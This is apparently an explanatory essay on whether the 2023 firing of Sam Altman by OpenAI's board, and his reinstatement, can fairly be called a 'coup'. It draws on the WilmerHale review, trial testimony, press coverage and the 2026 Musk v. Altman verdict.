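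Altman testified on 12 May that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said there had been "misunderstandings", called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. His denial concerns his intentions, so much of the complaint remains, because directors who keep receiving incomplete or contradictory information have a problem whether or not the chief executive means to deceive them.

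The only formal inquiry into the firing was the WilmerHale review, which ended in March 2024 after the firm's lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, the review concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

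"Did not mandate" means only that the directors were free to keep Altman. Their broad discretion also left them free to remove him, and WilmerHale's lawyers did not find, at least in the published summary, that they were wrong to do so. The lawyers also judged that the board's original announcement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", had accurately set out the directors' reasons. That clears the directors of inventing a pretext, but it does not establish that Altman had misled them.

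The summary gives little support for a firmer verdict. Fortune (2024) noted that it did not explain what had caused the "loss of trust" between Altman and the board. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and they expressed full confidence in him when they announced the findings. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he felt too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

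The reviewers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is compatible with McCauley's testimony to the jury that she was worried about whether the board could oversee the company when "the stakes" for safety were about to rise. Directors who distrust their chief executive can worry about that without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

### Two senses of "coup"

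If the directors had the authority to fire Altman, the firing was not a coup in the literal sense, because nobody seized power illegally or by force. A procedural mistake would hardly change this, because a majority of the board would still have been using the board's own power and could have repeated the vote with proper notice.

The board's authority to fire Altman does not rule out calling the firing a coup in the looser business sense. Even lawyers use the word for removals that break no law. Delaware Litigation (2021), a legal blog, described a "boardroom coup" by Alex Bäcker, who used a temporary majority at a board meeting to regain control of a company. The blog said he had done "nothing technically illegal" at the meeting, but the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that his deception of a fellow director was enough to undo his actions.

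Sutskever's own testimony supports a good case for calling Altman's firing a coup in this looser sense. He waited for the board to shrink until Altman's friends no longer had a majority, then secretly presented his complaints to half of the directors. He relied heavily on evidence from Murati, whom the board chose as Altman's replacement, and Altman had no chance to answer. Sutskever also testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He said he was "very unhappy about it" and recalled that Toner was the most supportive, though he did not know which side had proposed the merger, and the talks ended almost at once. An OpenAI employee could reasonably see all of this as a plot.

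The best reply is that Altman worked for the board. Boards commonly discuss a chief executive's future without him, and directors who think he is misleading them have an obvious reason not to warn him. Bäcker used his manoeuvre to regain a position, whereas none of the four directors took Altman's job. If secrecy and surprise are enough to make a coup, the word covers many ordinary dismissals and suggests that they were all somehow illegitimate.

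The reply shows only that "coup" is a loaded description, which could still be true. Conway could use "Board coup" in the looser sense to describe how the directors carried out the firing. He would have needed a further argument to show that they had taken a power that was not theirs, because acting secretly and hastily does not prove that.

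## How has the word figured in later accounts?

Some journalists kept calling the firing a "coup" long after Altman's return. Others wrote of his "ouster", and people inside OpenAI spoke of "the Blip". In a 2025 court filing, Musk's lawyers instead called the reinstatement a "coup" and accused Altman and Microsoft of carrying it out. The case ended in May 2026 without a ruling on either use of the word.

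### "The ringleader of a failed coup"

Toner first spoke at length about the firing in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024) covered the interview for Fortune in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. He introduced Toner as one of the "ringleaders" of an "ultimately unsuccessful coup to overthrow Sam Altman", and called the directors who had voted for it "the original four plotters". In November 2023, writing with Ivanova, he had used "ouster" and "dismissal". His language had become harsher, although the new information came from the board's side and was damaging to Altman.

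Hetzner also used the word in his summary of what Toner said, writing that she "blamed the coup on" a pattern of dishonesty by Altman. A hurried reader could easily think that Toner had admitted to a coup. In the passages he quotes, she speaks of "all four of us who fired him" and says that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it outright.

Hetzner wrote that Toner's remarks could on their own "be downplayed as sour grapes from the ringleader of a failed coup". He took them more seriously because Jan Leike, who had just resigned as joint head of an OpenAI safety team, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had also recently made damaging accusations. Toner did have an interest in defending her vote, so it was fair to look for support elsewhere. But she would have had the same interest if everyone had called the event a dismissal. "Ringleader" and "plotters" also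 suggest bad faith, which nothing in the interview supports.

Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took the opposite view of the firing. In October 2024 he said he was proud that his former student Sutskever had fired Altman, which would be an odd thing to say about a plotter.

After Sutskever's deposition of October 2025, Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup* used the word again, describing a "short-lived coup attempt" by directors who had "plotted" against Altman. According to the article, Sutskever waited for the right conditions, and then "he pounced, sending out the memo". The article doesn't mention that the independent directors had asked him for the evidence. Its subheading jokingly presents the affair as a plan, with "Ditch Altman" as the first step and "Merge with Anthropic" as the second, but by Sutskever's account the merger talks came after the firing. That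 sequence looks more like improvisation by a board in trouble than a plan.

When Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026, one headline described him as standing by his role in Altman's "Ouster". "Ouster" means that Altman did not leave by choice, but it does not indicate whether the directors were entitled to remove him. Reuters' headline about the same testimony did not use "coup" either, though its mention of a year spent gathering proof still suggested a plot.

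"Ouster" and "ousted" were common in business reporting by then. Less than a year after publishing Hetzner's article, Fortune (2025) wrote that the board had "briefly ousted" Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* referred to his "brief ouster".

### The Blip, the Battle of the Board and the books

OpenAI insiders call the days between Altman's firing and his reinstatement "the Blip". The name doesn't imply that anyone did wrong, but it does suggest a short interruption that didn't matter much, which plainly wasn't true for the directors who lost their seats.

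In *OpenAI #16* (2026), part of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the episode "the Battle of the Board" and treats it as the central event in OpenAI's history. This name has the advantage of covering the whole dispute, including the months of argument over empty board seats. It also implies that Altman was one of the combatants, while "coup" implies that he was only the target.

Mowshowitz was reviewing a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (April 2026). According to the passages he quotes, Altman flew home on the day of the firing and set up what Altman called a "sort of government-in-exile". The phrase implies much the same thing as "coup", since a government in exile considers itself the rightful one, but Altman had worked for the board that dismissed him.

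Farrow and Marantz were mainly interested in whether Altman could be trusted, so the directors appear in their account largely as people who had tried to restrain him. On a call after the firing, the board pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. "I can't change my personality," he replied, according to people on the call. Their account presents Altman's return as the alarming part. A technology executive told them that watching him outmanoeuvre everyone during the Blip was like watching "an A.G.I. breaking out of the box".

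The New Yorker investigation also describes an earlier alleged "coup". Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, kept notes of his disputes with Altman. They describe a meeting at which Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that he had heard on "good authority" that they were plotting a coup. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". The Amodeis left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with other colleagues. If the notes are accurate, Altman was already describing internal opposition as a coup about three years before his firing. That would make it slightly easier to believe McCauley's second-hand testimony that Altman and Brockman telephoned employees about an "evil coup". But the Amodeis now run a competitor, and the word "coup" may be the New Yorker's paraphrase of the notes.

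Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine China Entrepreneur, retells her account and calls the event a *bamian*, a formal word for removing someone from office. In this version, the directors considered milder measures first. Toner suggested giving Altman specific targets and reassessing him after 12 months, but Sutskever thought Altman would meet them and keep managing people the same way. The directors also discussed taking Brockman off the board.

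A quarrel over an academic paper then made matters worse. Toner had co-written a study that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic in some respects, and Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. When Sutskever checked, that director denied saying so and had not yet read the paper.

These details make the four directors look less like plotters and more like supervisors who had run out of ideas. The magazine also describes their failure to prepare an explanation for the staff, which these details don't excuse.

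Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Altman. A summary of an excerpt from it is titled *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which describes what happened to Altman and doesn't mention the directors. The film *Artificial* (2026) dramatises the events of November 2023, with Andrew Garfield as Altman and Yura Borisov as Sutskever.

China Entrepreneur returned to Hao's book after Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia, which it mentioned only briefly to introduce its account of Altman's removal. On 12 November 2026 the chipmaker announced, without giving a reason, that Huang, its co-founder, had resigned as chief executive and director. Nvidia soon took him back, and by 23 November the Scripps News headline *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026) was grouping him with chief executives whose boards had forced them out.

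### How the reinstatement became a "coup"

By the end of the first weekend, people had begun to apply the word to Altman's side. Fred Havemeyer, an analyst, said in the Washington Post that Nadella had "pulled off a coup of his own" by hiring Altman. He may have meant this as praise, since "pulling off a coup" ordinarily means succeeding at something clever and difficult. Musk's lawyers later used the word as an accusation.

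Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. His *Complaint* (2024) said that Altman and Microsoft had forced most of the board to resign and replaced them with people of their own choosing, in "a series of shocking developments". The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a passage, apparently from the same document, in which "a Board coup took place in November 2023". The next sentence describes the board's firing of Altman, so the "coup" could be the firing, the resignations that followed, or the whole affair.

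The *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025), filed in federal court on 22 May 2025, unambiguously uses "coup" for the ousting of the directors, treating them as the legitimate authority and Altman as the usurper. It describes how Microsoft and Altman forced out all but one of them, then lists who sat on the board "before this coup", including Altman himself. After describing his reinstatement on 21 November, the complaint adds: "The coup took Defendants just four days."

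Musk's lawyers based the charge on Microsoft's leverage. They alleged that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI, and could have crippled OpenAI by withholding computing power. They quoted Nadella's boast about OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them." They also pointed to the laboratory he had offered Altman and Brockman, and to the observer's seat Microsoft gained on the new board.

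Most of this shows that Microsoft could put pressure on the directors, but the complaint does not allege that the company actually cut off computing power or money. The lawyers' claim that Altman "handpicked" the new board is also too strong, because D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, proposed Summers. The lawyers had trouble deciding whose side D'Angelo was on, and elsewhere in the complaint they list him among the 2022 directors whose interests were aligned with Altman's.

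If "coup" means an illegal seizure of power, it is no more accurate for the reinstatement than for the firing. Microsoft was free to offer people jobs, employees were free to threaten to leave, and the directors agreed to the final terms. The looser business sense fits the reinstatement even worse, since Altman's supporters ran much of their campaign publicly on social media. Musk's lawyers did have one good point. The four directors who removed Altman had the formal power to do so, whereas Microsoft and the staff, who had no vote, pushed three of them off the board. If a coup is an overthrow of the people formally in charge, the reinstatement resembles one more closely than the firing does.

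### What the court decided

OpenAI, Altman and Brockman denied Musk's allegations and described him as a commercial rival trying to hold OpenAI back, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Microsoft said there was no evidence that it had helped anyone break a duty. Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest* reports that Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, called the arguments about Altman's firing a distraction in his closing argument. He also said Nadella's "above them" remark was about supporting OpenAI and Microsoft's own customers, and did not mean Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

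By then the "coup" had little to do with what the jury had to decide. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 15 January, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had let the claim against Microsoft go to trial. She relied on evidence, including a 2018 email and notes of a 2020 meeting, that Microsoft's executives might have known their investments were helping OpenAI break its obligations to donors. Her order does not mention the firing or the reinstatement.

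At the trial, Musk's lawyers used the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility, arguing that even his own board had not trusted him. The German broadcaster DW reported that Musk was also asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The directors had fired Altman themselves, but he was reinstated.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict (Michigan Public, 2026).

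The case turned on whether Musk had sued in time. He filed his federal suit in August 2024 and the time limit was three years, so the jury had to decide whether he had known enough to sue before August 2021, more than two years before the firing. What Altman, Microsoft and the directors did in November 2023 had no bearing on that question. OpenAI won, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman and Microsoft had carried out the "coup" that Musk alleged, or whether the older charge against the directors was true.

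### Did the word help to defeat the board?

No published study appears to have measured the word's effect in November 2023. It would be hard to measure because nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter within about a day, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.

The order of events suggests that press coverage did not start the revolt. Employees were already saying "coup" on Friday afternoon, and the executives threatened to leave the same day, before Swisher's posts and the weekend's headlines. The word gave the staff a short way to express their anger, and repeating it may have helped the anger spread. If Altman and Brockman did phone employees about an "evil coup", they were also using the word to try to win them over.

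But the board had bigger problems than the word "coup". China Entrepreneur recounts that about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out a staff question about whether a specific incident had led to the firing, and Sutskever said he could not give details. The directors had assumed that the company would carry on under Murati. Sutskever had expected employees not to care much either way, according to Gizmodo, but they did care, and the board had no explanation to give them.

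The employees also had practical reasons to want Altman back. Many stood to gain from the share sale, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to resign much less risky. Even someone with no opinion of Altman could fear that OpenAI was about to collapse. These pressures would have existed even if everyone had called the event a dismissal.

The effect of the board's silence is harder to separate from the effect of the word, because "coup" offered an explanation when the directors gave almost none. If the directors had described even one clear example of Altman's conduct that Friday, employees would have had a competing account. On this evidence, the word probably made the directors' bad position somewhat worse, but they would very likely have lost without it.

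The word may have had more effect on the directors' later reputations, as Hetzner's remark about "sour grapes" suggests, but investors seem to have reacted to the firing itself. Fortune reported in 2025 that it had made many of them realize that a board devoted to OpenAI's mission could act against their financial interests. They told Altman they did not want the nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk again.
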